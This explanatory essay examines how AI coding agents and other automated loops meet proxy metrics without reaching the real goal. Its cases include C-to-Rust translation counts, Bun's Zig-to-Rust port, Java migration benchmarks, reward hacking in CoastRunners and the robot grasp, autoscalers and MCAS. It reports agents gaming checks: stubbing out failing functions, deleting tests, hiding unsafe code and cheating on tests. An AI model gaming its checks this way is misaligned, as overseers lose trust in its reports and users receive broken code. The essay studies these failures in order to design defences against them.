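Many projects can't remove all unsafe code. The American military research agency DARPA funds a programme called TRACTOR to automate translating C into Rust. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the translations should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer and eliminate memory-safety vulnerabilities. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) describe their tests of these translations in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*. They point out that a translated library needs some unsafe code because it must keep the original's interface so that C programs can still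 call it. Their tool counts the operations that need the `unsafe` label, but it can't determine which of them were necessary.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. *SACTOR* (2025) measures the share of a program's words and symbols that are in unsafe code. *C2SaferRust* (2025) counts raw pointers, as well as unsafe lines, type casts and function calls. An agent could easily lower a single count, for example by merging ten unsafe blocks into one. *ENCRUST* (2026) uses five measures because a tool can remove unsafe blocks and leave the raw pointers in place. *Beyond Source Code* (2026) counts blocks, lines and casts to check whether a translation avoids unsafe code or merely repeats C's patterns in Rust.

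### Lower counts with the same faults

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that was made to look safer without becoming safer. The function checks whether a file name, passed as a raw pointer, is "." or "..". C2Rust, which translates C by fixed rules, labelled the whole function unsafe. C2SaferRust, which uses a language model to improve C2Rust's output, removed that label and marked only one line unsafe.

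The new version still follows whatever pointer it receives, so an invalid one can still cause a memory error. Before the change, the compiler would have required every caller to use an unsafe block, which is at least a reminder to check the pointer. Now any code can call the function without a warning. C2SaferRust's line count includes the whole body of an unsafe function, so the change reduced the count to one without reducing the danger.

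A translator can also replace pointers with positions in a list. In this invented example, the program remembers which customer should get an invoice.

```rust
let mut customers = vec!["Ada", "Ben"];
let invoice_to = 1;       // the C program had a pointer here
customers[1] = "Cleo";    // Ben leaves and Cleo gets his place
println!("{}", customers[invoice_to]);  // prints "Cleo"
```

The code contains no raw pointers or unsafe code, but Cleo gets Ben's invoice because Rust checks only that position 1 exists. If the program had stored a Rust reference to Ben's entry, the compiler would have rejected code that replaced the entry with Cleo's while the reference was still in use.

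This is still better than the C version, where a bad pointer might let an attacker overwrite unrelated memory. But the count reflects only the removal of the memory error, not the logic error that replaced it.

*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) compares its tool, Rustine, with three other approaches on the usual measures. For one program, the other approaches left between 16 and 21 raw pointer declarations and between 604 and 1,621 unsafe lines, while Rustine left none of either. That is a gain in memory safety, but these counts don't measure whether the program's logic is right.

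Logic errors in the C original usually survive translation, partly because the tests require them to. Okhravi and colleagues call a translation correct if its output matches that of the compiled C program, so a translation that fixes a wrong calculation would fail. This is a sensible rule for a migration, since users may depend on the old result. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some classes of vulnerability persist when language models translate C into Rust.

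Sometimes a translation includes safe code but doesn't use it. Okhravi and colleagues describe one in which an unsafe wrapper was supposed to make a safe internal function available to C programs. The wrapper instead contained its own complete version of the logic and never called the safe function. They also saw translations that turned off linter rules for an entire project, which hid relevant warnings from the automatic score. So they also have people review the code and rate it from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including error handling and project structure.

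### Eighteen kinds of problem instead of one

Tadesse and colleagues looked beyond unsafe code. They compared four Rust versions of each of seven command-line programs from GNU coreutils, including "cat" and "pwd". C2Rust, C2SaferRust and TranslationGym each produced one version, and experienced Rust developers wrote the fourth. TranslationGym has a language model translate the C directly. The researchers sorted warnings from Clippy, Rust's official linter, and from GPT-4o into 18 categories.

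No translator matched the human-written versions in every category. TranslationGym came closest overall, with no statistically significant difference from the human code, but Clippy found far more redundant code in its output than in any other version. TranslationGym's memory allocation function also stopped the program when an allocation failed, while C2SaferRust's returned an empty pointer that the caller could handle.

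C2SaferRust is meant to make C2Rust's output safer, but its overall warnings didn't differ significantly from C2Rust's under either tool. The study covered only seven programs, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, a team that tracked only the number of unsafe lines would have expected a clearer difference.

The choice of sensor also affected which problems were found. Clippy reported no thread-safety problems in any version, although C2Rust's output contained global variables that several threads could change at once. Clippy's rules mostly cover mistakes in ordinary Rust and can miss those in C-style Rust. GPT-4o flagged the variables, but its warnings are also a proxy, and nobody confirmed all of them by hand.

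The comparison probably makes the translators look better than they are, because it uses warnings per thousand lines. The human version of "pwd" has 163 lines and C2Rust's has 5,859. At the same warning rate, the C2Rust version would contain 36 times as many warnings.

### Bun's move to Rust in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. In May 2026, he had AI agents port all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he moved to Rust because of crashes and memory leaks, many of which happened because the program freed memory twice, used it after freeing it or never freed it.

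Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port, so his account is also good publicity for his employer's product. He discloses this at the top of the account.

The port used about fifty loops, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner first had Claude write a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried it on three files. The agents then translated all 1,448 files before anyone tried to get the result working.

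Next, the loops worked through a series of signals, starting with about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents cleared one part of the program at a time. They then fixed crashes in basic commands so that Bun could run tests, and after that the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude immediately began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that don't do the work. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within a few hours.

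Many stubs would probably have failed later anyway, because a function that does nothing usually breaks a test that depends on it. Using several signals in turn helped because a trick that got code to compile would often fail the tests.

### What Sumner checked beyond the tests

At least two agents reviewed every change, and their only job was to find faults. They saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code closed a connection and freed its memory while another library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

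Sumner also read much of the code alongside the Zig original and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of automated security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of generated input to try to make it fail. By July, the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests.

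The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. The test suite must have missed them, because every test had passed at the time of the merge. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds. The program worked in testing builds, but release builds would have skipped the step.

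Another regression came from a placeholder. The agents set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. Neither the tests nor the reviewing agents had stopped the mistake.

### 13,365 unsafe blocks

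Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, found 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. In July, Sumner reported about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, so the number had hardly changed. About 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks, and 78% of the blocks were a single line, typically for a pointer from C++ or a call to a C library.

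Bun's Zig code contained the same kinds of risky operation that the Rust port marks as `unsafe`, but Zig has no such label. Measured by the number of `unsafe` labels, the port made Bun worse because the old count was zero, even though the team can at least use the labels to find the risky code.

The more serious problem was in code without the label. In May, a bug report described a function that stores the address of a piece of text. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains that a program could store the address, discard the text and then try to retrieve it. The program would receive a reference to memory that no longer held the text. The calling code contained nothing unsafe, so Rust's compiler should have prevented this.

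According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix was to label the function unsafe, which makes the danger visible to callers and raises the count. C2SaferRust's change to the file-name function did the opposite.

The audit's priorities were the same. The first of its eight steps was to repair functions presented as safe that aren't, with a note that this wouldn't change the count. It also didn't count a block as fixed if a wrapper merely hid the risk. That first step wouldn't have helped a loop whose only goal was to reduce the count from 13,365 to 4,000.

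The person who reported the bug had used Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and detects many memory errors. Bun's team now runs it on a growing part of the code. Miri can check only the executions it runs, so a clean result can't show that code is safe for every possible caller, according to the Rust project's documentation.

Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, also responded to the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he recalls that Sumner used to take on problems he wasn't ready for, with mediocre engineering results. This is more a criticism of Sumner's earlier habits than evidence about the Rust code, and Kelley has an obvious interest in Zig's reputation.

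### Why Bun's tests were a good target

Despite the 19 regressions, passing the tests seems to have been a fairly reliable measure of whether the port preserved Bun's behaviour. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code.

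Several things made the measure hold up:

- The tests were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both the Zig and the Rust version.
- The suite was very large. On Linux, it ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks.
- Most of it was older than the port, so the agents hadn't written tests to suit their own code.
- The agents didn't delete or skip any tests, and Sumner checked that they were running.
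- For the port itself, the team wanted the same behaviour as before, which is what tests measure best.

Sumner's decision to ask for Rust that closely resembled the Zig code, and to leave improvements for later, may matter most. It meant that the count measured the immediate aim much more closely than it would in a migration that is also supposed to improve error handling.

The tests couldn't show whether Bun had become more stable, so the team measured stability separately. In one experiment, Bun built the same project 2,000 times without restarting. Memory use reached 6,745 MB in the old version and 609 MB in the new one. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig release.

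Not all of this came from the translation, since the team kept fixing leaks afterwards. But Sumner says an earlier attempt to fix the build leak in Zig was never merged because, without Rust's automatic clean-up, it was harder to be confident in the change. The company took these measurements itself, but memory use is a much closer measure of what the team wanted than the number of passing tests or unsafe blocks.

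### Upgrades inside Google

Companies more often upgrade a language version or library than replace a whole language. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) describe several such projects in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* In one, Google's advertising division changed 32-bit identifiers to 64-bit ones, which allow far larger numbers. The AI wrote about 80% of the code changes that engineers merged, and the engineers estimated that using AI halved the migration time.

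In a migration from 32-bit to 64-bit identifiers, a team could count the remaining 32-bit identifiers, but the aim is to keep identifiers from becoming too large for the code that handles them. The easiest way for an agent to lower the count would be to declare an identifier as 64-bit and convert it back wherever the old code requires 32 bits. The program would compile and pass tests that use small identifiers, then fail on the first one that doesn't fit in 32 bits.

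Google's two figures describe how much work the AI did and how much time it saved. They suggest that the migration took less effort, which was one of Google's aims, but they are not success rates and don't show whether every identifier can now safely grow.

### Minimal and maximal upgrades

*MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates under two definitions. The Amazon researchers collected 5,102 open-source projects written for Java 8, released in 2014, and selected 300 harder ones for their experiments. The task is to move each project to Java 17.

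A minimal migration has to meet four conditions. The project must build and pass its tests, the compiled files must be in Java 17's format, the test methods must keep their names, and the number of tests that run must not fall. The last two conditions stop an agent from deleting or disabling tests. A maximal migration must also use the latest major version of every library, as of November 2024. Teams often upgrade Java because newer libraries require it, so the maximal definition better reflects why they migrate.

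The results in the table are from the 2026 edition of the study. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had one attempt at each project.

| Method | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewriting rules, no AI | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Agent told to make the build pass | 71.7% | 15.3% |
| Agent also told to update libraries | not measured | 45.7% |
| The same, with a tool to look up versions | not measured | 53.3% |

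The agent that was told only to make the build pass completed 215 minimal migrations, but just 46 of them were also maximal. In the other 169 projects, the loop would have reported success with at least one outdated library still in place.

Nobody had mentioned the libraries, so this doesn't mean that the agent ignored what its users wanted. Adding one sentence to its instructions tripled the maximal success rate. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the model lacked the newest version numbers, and the lookup tool helped with those. The study's summary makes the gap look small by giving rates of 71.67% and 53.33%, which come from differently equipped agents.

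When Liu and colleagues weakened the check to require only that the code compile, the agent's measured success rate rose from 71.7% to 97.7%. The edition also includes newer open models with the best set-up, and GLM-5 did best among them, with 45.3% maximal migrations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, so current agents may do better than any of these.

Even the maximal definition is a proxy, because a project can have the latest libraries and still use them insecurely. Half of the 300 projects also have fewer than nine test cases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for untested lines, passing the tests shows only that the code compiles.

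### Checking how much code the tests reach

In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) tried to close that gap using 228 Java projects whose tests run at least half of the code. An agent must build the project, pass the original tests, and keep test coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) within five percentage points of its original value. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did this in 52.3% of the upgrades to Java 17. This rate isn't directly comparable with those from Amazon's benchmark because the projects and conditions differ.

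The coverage rule is meant to catch agents that delete failing tests or awkward parts of the program. To set the limit, the researchers examined 50 attempts by hand. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, while every drop of more than 5 points came from an agent that had gamed the task. Many other gamed attempts stayed within the limit, so the benchmark still counts some of them as successes.

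Test coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, so it can rise when an agent deletes useful code. Suppose a program has 1,000 lines and the tests run 600 of them. If an agent deletes a 100-line feature that no test uses, coverage rises from 60% to 67%. The project still builds and every original test passes, so the loss goes unnoticed until customers try to use the feature.

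## The same failure in other automated systems

Automated loops in games, robotics, data centres and web design can also reach their targets without achieving what their designers intended. Some of these failures are easier to see than those in code. For example, anyone can tell whether a boat in a racing game has finished the race. A loop on the Boeing 737 MAX also failed, but it acted on a false sensor reading, which calls for a different remedy.

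### A boat race without a finish

In 2016, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The agent tried out actions and gradually came to favour those that earned more points. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets laid out beside the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race.

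The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

The boat did hit all those targets, so its score was correct, but the score didn't measure what the researchers wanted. They had also included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, where ranking algorithms by score would have put one that never finished the race ahead of one that raced like a person.

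DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward, which pays an agent for steps on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such a reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that it pays only for changes in some quantity Φ that depends on the current state. If future points count as much as present ones, the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

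*F* = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

If the potential Φ is the boat's distance along the course, the boat earns 50 points for moving 50 metres forward and loses them when it comes back, so a full circle in the lagoon earns nothing. The game would still need a separate reward for finishing, because a potential-based reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Counting the violations that remain protects a refactoring loop in the same way, because an agent gains nothing by adding a violation and then removing it.

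OpenAI suggested several remedies, including human feedback, and thought that even a very small amount of feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon.

### A robot hand in front of the camera

Half a year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents from such feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward predictor learned from the answers, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the method assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

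*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

The method mostly worked well. With 700 human comparisons per task, it nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of training on the game's own score, because people gave credit for getting closer to the car in front, while the score only rewarded passing it. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

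OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators had trouble judging depth. In a simple camera, a point's horizontal position in the image depends on its sideways distance divided by its distance from the lens, so a ball 20 cm to the right and 100 cm away appears in the same place as a hand 10 cm to the right and 50 cm away.

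If people can't tell a fake grasp from a real one, they will choose each about half the time. The formula gives *P* = ½ only when *R*₁ = *R*₂, so the predictor learns to reward both equally. Training then no longer favours the real grasp, and the fake one is much easier. The agent needn't have had any concept of a camera or of deception.

More comparisons from the same camera would hardly have helped, because they don't average out a mistake that everybody makes. The method allows only for random error, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

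Feedback can also become outdated. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies never ended. The predictor had learned from clips of early play and captured only part of the true reward, which makes this an extremal failure. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes. HumanLayer's reviewers do something similar when they comment on each new pull request.

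### Busy servers and waiting customers

Both agents found their tricks by searching for behaviour that scored well. A control loop can fail in the same way even without searching, by holding the wrong variable at its set point.

Large websites often run many identical copies of a program. An autoscaler adds copies when demand rises and removes them when it falls. The one in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* is a control loop that takes a reading every 15 seconds by default and calculates

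new number of copies = current number × (reading / target), rounded up.

If the target processor load is 60% and ten copies average 90%, the autoscaler requests a total of 15 copies. By default, it does nothing if the reading is within 10% of the target.

Processor load is easy to measure and often rises with demand, but customers care about how long they wait. Suppose an online shop runs ten copies of its software, each on one processor. Each order first waits for an answer from a database and then needs 60 milliseconds of processor time. The database can answer at most 100 orders a second. At that rate, the copies together do six seconds of processor work every second, which is a 60% load.

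On a busy day, 120 orders arrive each second. The database still passes on only 100, so the load stays at 60% and the autoscaler does nothing. The queue for the database grows by 20 orders a second. After a minute, 1,200 orders are waiting, and a new customer waits 12 seconds.

It gets worse if the database slows down to 50 orders a second. The load drops to 30%, and after a default delay of five minutes, the autoscaler removes half the copies, as it would on a quiet night. When the database recovers, the five remaining copies are too few to process its answers.

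Kubernetes also accepts custom metrics, so the team could use the waiting time instead. With a target of one second and a reading of 12 seconds, the formula gives 120 copies. But the database still handles only 100 orders a second, so the queue keeps growing while the processor load falls to 5%. The autoscaler now measures the right thing, but adding copies can't shorten the wait, so somebody has to make the database faster.

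Waiting time would still be useful alongside processor load. When a team specifies several measures, Kubernetes calculates a number of copies for each and uses the largest, so a low processor load couldn't make it remove copies while customers were waiting.

The documentation warns of a smaller gap of this kind. A copy can contain several programs in separate containers, and the autoscaler usually combines their processor use into one reading. Suppose the web server uses 95% of the processor time reserved for it, and a logging program with an equal reservation uses 15%. The combined reading is 55%, so the autoscaler adds no copies, although the web server is close to its limit. A team can avoid this by basing scaling on the web server's container alone.

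The shop's load stops reflecting waiting time because the bottleneck has moved to the database. This would happen even if nobody used load as a target, so it isn't quite an example of Goodhart's law.

### Pages that pass the accessibility checker

Accessibility checkers work much like linters, scanning web pages for barriers to people with disabilities. Many of their rules come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). One guideline is that every meaningful image should have a text alternative, so that a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud, can describe the image to a blind person.

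*Why Automated Accessibility Testing Isn't Enough*, a page from the state agency Illinois DoIT, includes a "button" that passes most automated checks but violates five WCAG criteria. The button is an image of text with no text alternative for blind users. It responds only to a mouse, and its colours have too little contrast.

A programmer could build a similar button like this:

```html
<!-- An empty box with a picture of the words "Apply now" -->
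<div class="apply-picture" onclick="apply()"></div>

<!-- A real button -->
<button onclick="apply()">Apply now</button>
```

In the first version, a separate style sheet sets the picture as the empty box's background. A rule that flags images without a text alternative doesn't match, because the page has no image element there. Rules that flag unnamed buttons or low-contrast text don't match either, because the box is neither a button nor text.

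An agent could clear a long list of image violations by turning every image into a background image, or by giving each one the description "image", which satisfies any rule that only checks whether a description exists.

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) built a web page with deliberate barriers, including wrong descriptions, to test accessibility checkers. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least accessible webpage* (2017) reports 143 failures on the page, in 19 categories. The team included some that it expected tools to miss, such as flashing content without a warning and text that wasn't in plain language.

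Testing an accessibility checker on a page with known faults gives its recall, but the result depends on which faults the page has. Suppose a checker finds 50 of 143 faults, or 35%. If somebody adds 57 images without descriptions and the checker finds them all, its recall rises to 107 out of 200, or about 54%, although the checker is no better than before. A plain count also gives a photo without a description the same weight as an order button that keyboard users can't press.

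Manual reviews find other kinds of problems. In *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, Roselli (2023) compared his own review of a web page with the results of four free checkers. Under the criterion for text alternatives, for example, he listed a logo that had none and 17 icons whose alternative text only repeated the words after them. He left a cell in his table blank where a checker found no failures, but stressed that a blank doesn't mean the page passed, or even that the criterion didn't apply.

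Roselli also acknowledges that extensive testing might show that users prefer something he had marked as a problem. An expert's list is a better proxy than a checker's, but only users can confirm that they can use the page, which is the aim.

### A false reading on the Boeing 737 MAX

The game's score and the shop's processor load were both accurate, but a loop on the Boeing 737 MAX received an incorrect number.

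The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward, which affect how its nose pitches at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. When the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. One command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

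On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), concluded that false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor had activated MCAS.

According to the official Indonesian report, quoted in the FAA review, the Lion Air sensor was a replacement that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair without anyone noticing. The onboard unit that relayed its readings could detect a broken wire but not a bent vane or a bad calibration, so it labelled the false values "valid".

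Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset the software, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again because the reading was still high. Each command moved the stabiliser further by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate by pulling on the control column alone.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including the decision to make MCAS rely on one sensor.

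The fault was in the sensor reading, much like the thermometer that reads two degrees high. It wasn't a case of Goodhart's law, because nobody had optimised the reading and the angle of attack was a suitable quantity for MCAS to use. The main remedy was that MCAS now compares both of the aircraft's sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off for the rest of the flight. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, which is presumably why the software doesn't just pick one.

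Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too high, and the software must leave the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft with the column. The sensor's repair manual now includes a final independent check for bias.

Comparing two sensors exposes an error only if the error doesn't affect both. A second camera next to the first would also have shown a hand covering the object.

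| System | Would a second sensor of the same kind help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | no, it would count the same targets | a reward for finishing |
| Robot hand | no, unless it had a different view | a picture that shows depth |
| Autoscaler | no, the load is correct | measuring the wait and speeding up the database |
| Accessibility checker | only if it had different rules | disabled people trying the page |
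| MCAS | yes | comparing two sensors and limiting each response |

### What carries over to code

A refactoring loop can have either problem. Suppose a colleague renames the folder that HumanLayer's rule searches while 80 old procedures remain. The next scan finds nothing, so the loop stops. A second tool that looked for the procedures independently would expose this false reading by reporting 80. But if the agent had translated every procedure line for line and left the error handling as poor as before, both tools would correctly report zero.

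The autoscaler's treatment of missing data would also suit a migration. Kubernetes treats copies with no reading as exactly at the target when calculating whether to remove copies, and as idle when calculating whether to add them. Either assumption makes the change smaller. A migration script could likewise treat a scan that read no files as a failed scan rather than as a sign that the migration is finished.

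The two cases differ in other ways. Physical sensors wear out and drift, while a search rule always gives the same result for the same code, so repeating the scan adds nothing. (Repeating does help with ratings from a language model, which can vary between attempts.) The pilots had only seconds between MCAS commands, but a team that gets one pull request a day has time to read it and can undo the change later.

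The autoscaler can only choose how many copies to run, so it can't make a busy processor look idle. A coding agent is more like the boat and the robot hand, because it can rewrite almost anything the sensor reads and sometimes the sensor's settings.

The boat agent could learn only from the game and its score, and nobody could tell it to finish the race. A team can tell a coding agent that the engineer on night duty needs to know why an invoice failed. This is an advantage over the agents of 2016, though the coding agent may not act on what it reads. In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter instructions made little difference to GPT-5's cheating on repair tasks.

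## Checks and limits that keep the measure informative

Telling an agent not to game a measure does not reliably work, so a team also needs better measures, limits on how hard the loop optimizes for them, and people who check the results.

### Counting the property the team wants

HumanLayer's search rule counts procedures still in the old form. Another rule could count procedures whose type lists the specific errors they may return, which is closer to the reason for the migration. In the invented migration of 150 procedures, HumanLayer's count ended at zero although 42 procedures still handled errors badly. The other count would have ended at 108 out of 150.

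The search rule overlooked 15 procedures, so the team needs the total from an independent source to notice that 42 are missing. The team could take the list from the running server, which has to register each procedure before other programs can call it.

The old rule would accept both of these procedures:

```ts
// Hides the cause of every failure
const getInvoice = (id: string) =>
  loadInvoice(id).pipe(
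    Effect.catchAll(() => Effect.succeed("something went wrong"))
  );

// Records the failure and passes it on
const getInvoice = (id: string) =>
  loadInvoice(id).pipe(
    Effect.tapError((error) => Effect.logError(error))
  );
```

A count of specific errors would include only the version that passes them on. But an agent can write a type that lists errors the procedure never returns, and TypeScript will accept it. To find out what the procedure really does, the team would need a test that causes a failure.

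If the aim is code that is easier to modify, a team could make the same few typical changes before and after a refactoring, in throwaway copies, and compare the number of files touched. This would measure the aim fairly directly, but only for the kinds of change the team tried. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on Fowler's website, treats a rise in the number of files that a small adjustment touches as an early warning. In the TypeScript dashboard it describes, which its author rebuilt with AI, a change to how users choose a date range touched over 40 files.

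### A second measure that the shortcut makes worse

Most shortcuts leave traces that a team can count. Suppressing a warning adds a comment, loosening a type adds an "any", and copying a function adds duplicate code. Each needs its own count, because an agent that can't add suppressions may loosen types instead.

The team can subtract the second measure from the main score or treat it as a limit. Suppose a change improves the main measure by *a* and worsens the second by *b*. If the second measure has weight *w* in a combined score, the loop accepts the change whenever

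*a* > *wb*.

A big enough gain can therefore outweigh any amount of damage. With a limit, the loop accepts the change only if *b* is zero or less. But a limit also blocks good changes that do temporary damage, such as the correct fix that raised the number of type errors from one to five. The loop could send such changes to a person instead of rejecting them.

A second measure catches only the shortcuts its designer thought of. After Crucible's developer penalised copied functions, the agent copied interfaces and constants. In the dashboard project, limits on the length of files and functions led to useful refactoring, but also to ever smaller React components that passed long lists of properties to each other. The project also limited the number of arguments, but a React component receives all its properties as a single object, so they would count as one argument.

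Sometimes a general rule closes a gap in the checks. The dashboard's author set rules for which folders could import code from which others, but agents created new folders that no rule covered. The author then required every new file to be in one of the planned folders.

### Exceptions that reviewers can see

If a loop must reach zero warnings, the agent has to do something about every warning, including false alarms. An official way to make exceptions reduces that pressure.

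In the dashboard project, the linter's messages included advice for the agent. When the agent used "any", the advice was to decide whether a proper type was worthwhile and, if not, to suppress the warning with a comment giving the reason. When code exceeded a limit on length or complexity and refactoring seemed unnecessary or impossible, the agent could raise the limit slightly for that case. Unlike a suppression, a higher limit still produces a warning if the code gets much worse.

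The author found these exceptions a good place to start a code review. The agent often raised the complexity limit, although it suggested good refactorings when pressed. Complexity was the only category whose message included no advice that raising the limit should be a rare exception. This suggests that the wording of the message matters, but the evidence is one person's experience with one program.

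The method relies on the agent's judgement, which can be wrong. In the CodeCureAgent study, 19 of 100 inspected suppressions silenced a valid warning. Small increases to a limit can also add up. Raising a limit of 10 by one ten times doubles it, so a team should record the original limits and check the total increase.

### Rules the agent can't edit

An agent that can edit the search rule, the baseline or the tests can reach zero without improving any code. To prevent this, the workflow can run the check with the main branch's copy of these files instead of the pull request's. It can also require a person to approve any change to the files.

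In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up programs. They ran the final check in a fresh copy of the code, so that nothing an agent had written could alter the original function or the rules for accepting a new one.

This protects the measuring tool but not the code it measures, so an agent that can't edit the search rule can still rename the function that the rule looks for.

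### Hidden tests and deliberate faults

Hidden tests catch programs that work only for the examples the agent has seen. Such programs contributed to the gaps in *SpecBench*. The tests stay informative only if the loop doesn't use their results. If the loop retries until a hidden test passes, it selects for programs that pass that test, even though the agent never reads it.

Ye and colleagues used hidden tests when they had agents port 40 programs to another language. The agents that repaired a port didn't see some of the tests used to judge their repairs, and the researchers measured each finished port once on a separate hidden set. The ports passed 87.7% of the 18,642 hidden tests that the original programs passed, so about one tested behaviour in eight still differed. A single agent working without this system passed 68.2%, and its ports of nine programs passed none. The experiment doesn't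 isolate the benefit of hiding tests, because the system also combined several agents and generated new tests.

Mutation testing checks a program's tests. A tool makes a small deliberate fault in the program, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If any test fails, the fault has been caught; otherwise, the mutant survives. For example, if the tool changes a plus to a minus in the function that calculates an invoice's due date, a test that only checks whether the function returns a date will still pass.

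The tests ran every statement in one file of the dashboard project (100% statement coverage), but 13 mutants survived in it. The file had no tests of its own. A large test of the whole application happened to run its code without checking much of what the code did.

Mutation testing is slow because the tests must run again for each mutant, and the dashboard's author started it by hand instead of running it continuously. Some mutants survive because the mutation doesn't change the program's behaviour. An agent told to eliminate surviving mutants can write tests that pass only if the program keeps its current behaviour, including its mistakes.

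### Proving that behaviour stayed the same

Even good tests check only some inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Ye and colleagues had agents work in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. For each function *f*, the agent had to write a faster function *f*′ and a proof that

*f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*) for every input *x*.

The existing function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. An agent could write a special case that gets past tests, but it can't prove that two functions are equal when they aren't, as long as Lean's proof checker is sound.

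One function looked for the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. It tried both taking and skipping each number, so each extra number in a rising list doubled the work. The agent replaced it with a version that uses a table, and its work grows only with the square of the list's length. The new version ran more than 4,000 times as fast, and the proof covered lists of any length.

The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers tested them on 189 standalone functions and on 17 applications they had ported to Lean.

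| | Standalone functions | Functions in applications | Whole applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster with a proof | 156 of 189 | 92 rewrites, all faster | 47 of 51 usage scenarios |
| Average speed-up (geometric mean) | 1.85 times | 1.86 times | 1.12 times |
| Median speed-up | 1.12 times | 1.40 times | 1.08 times |

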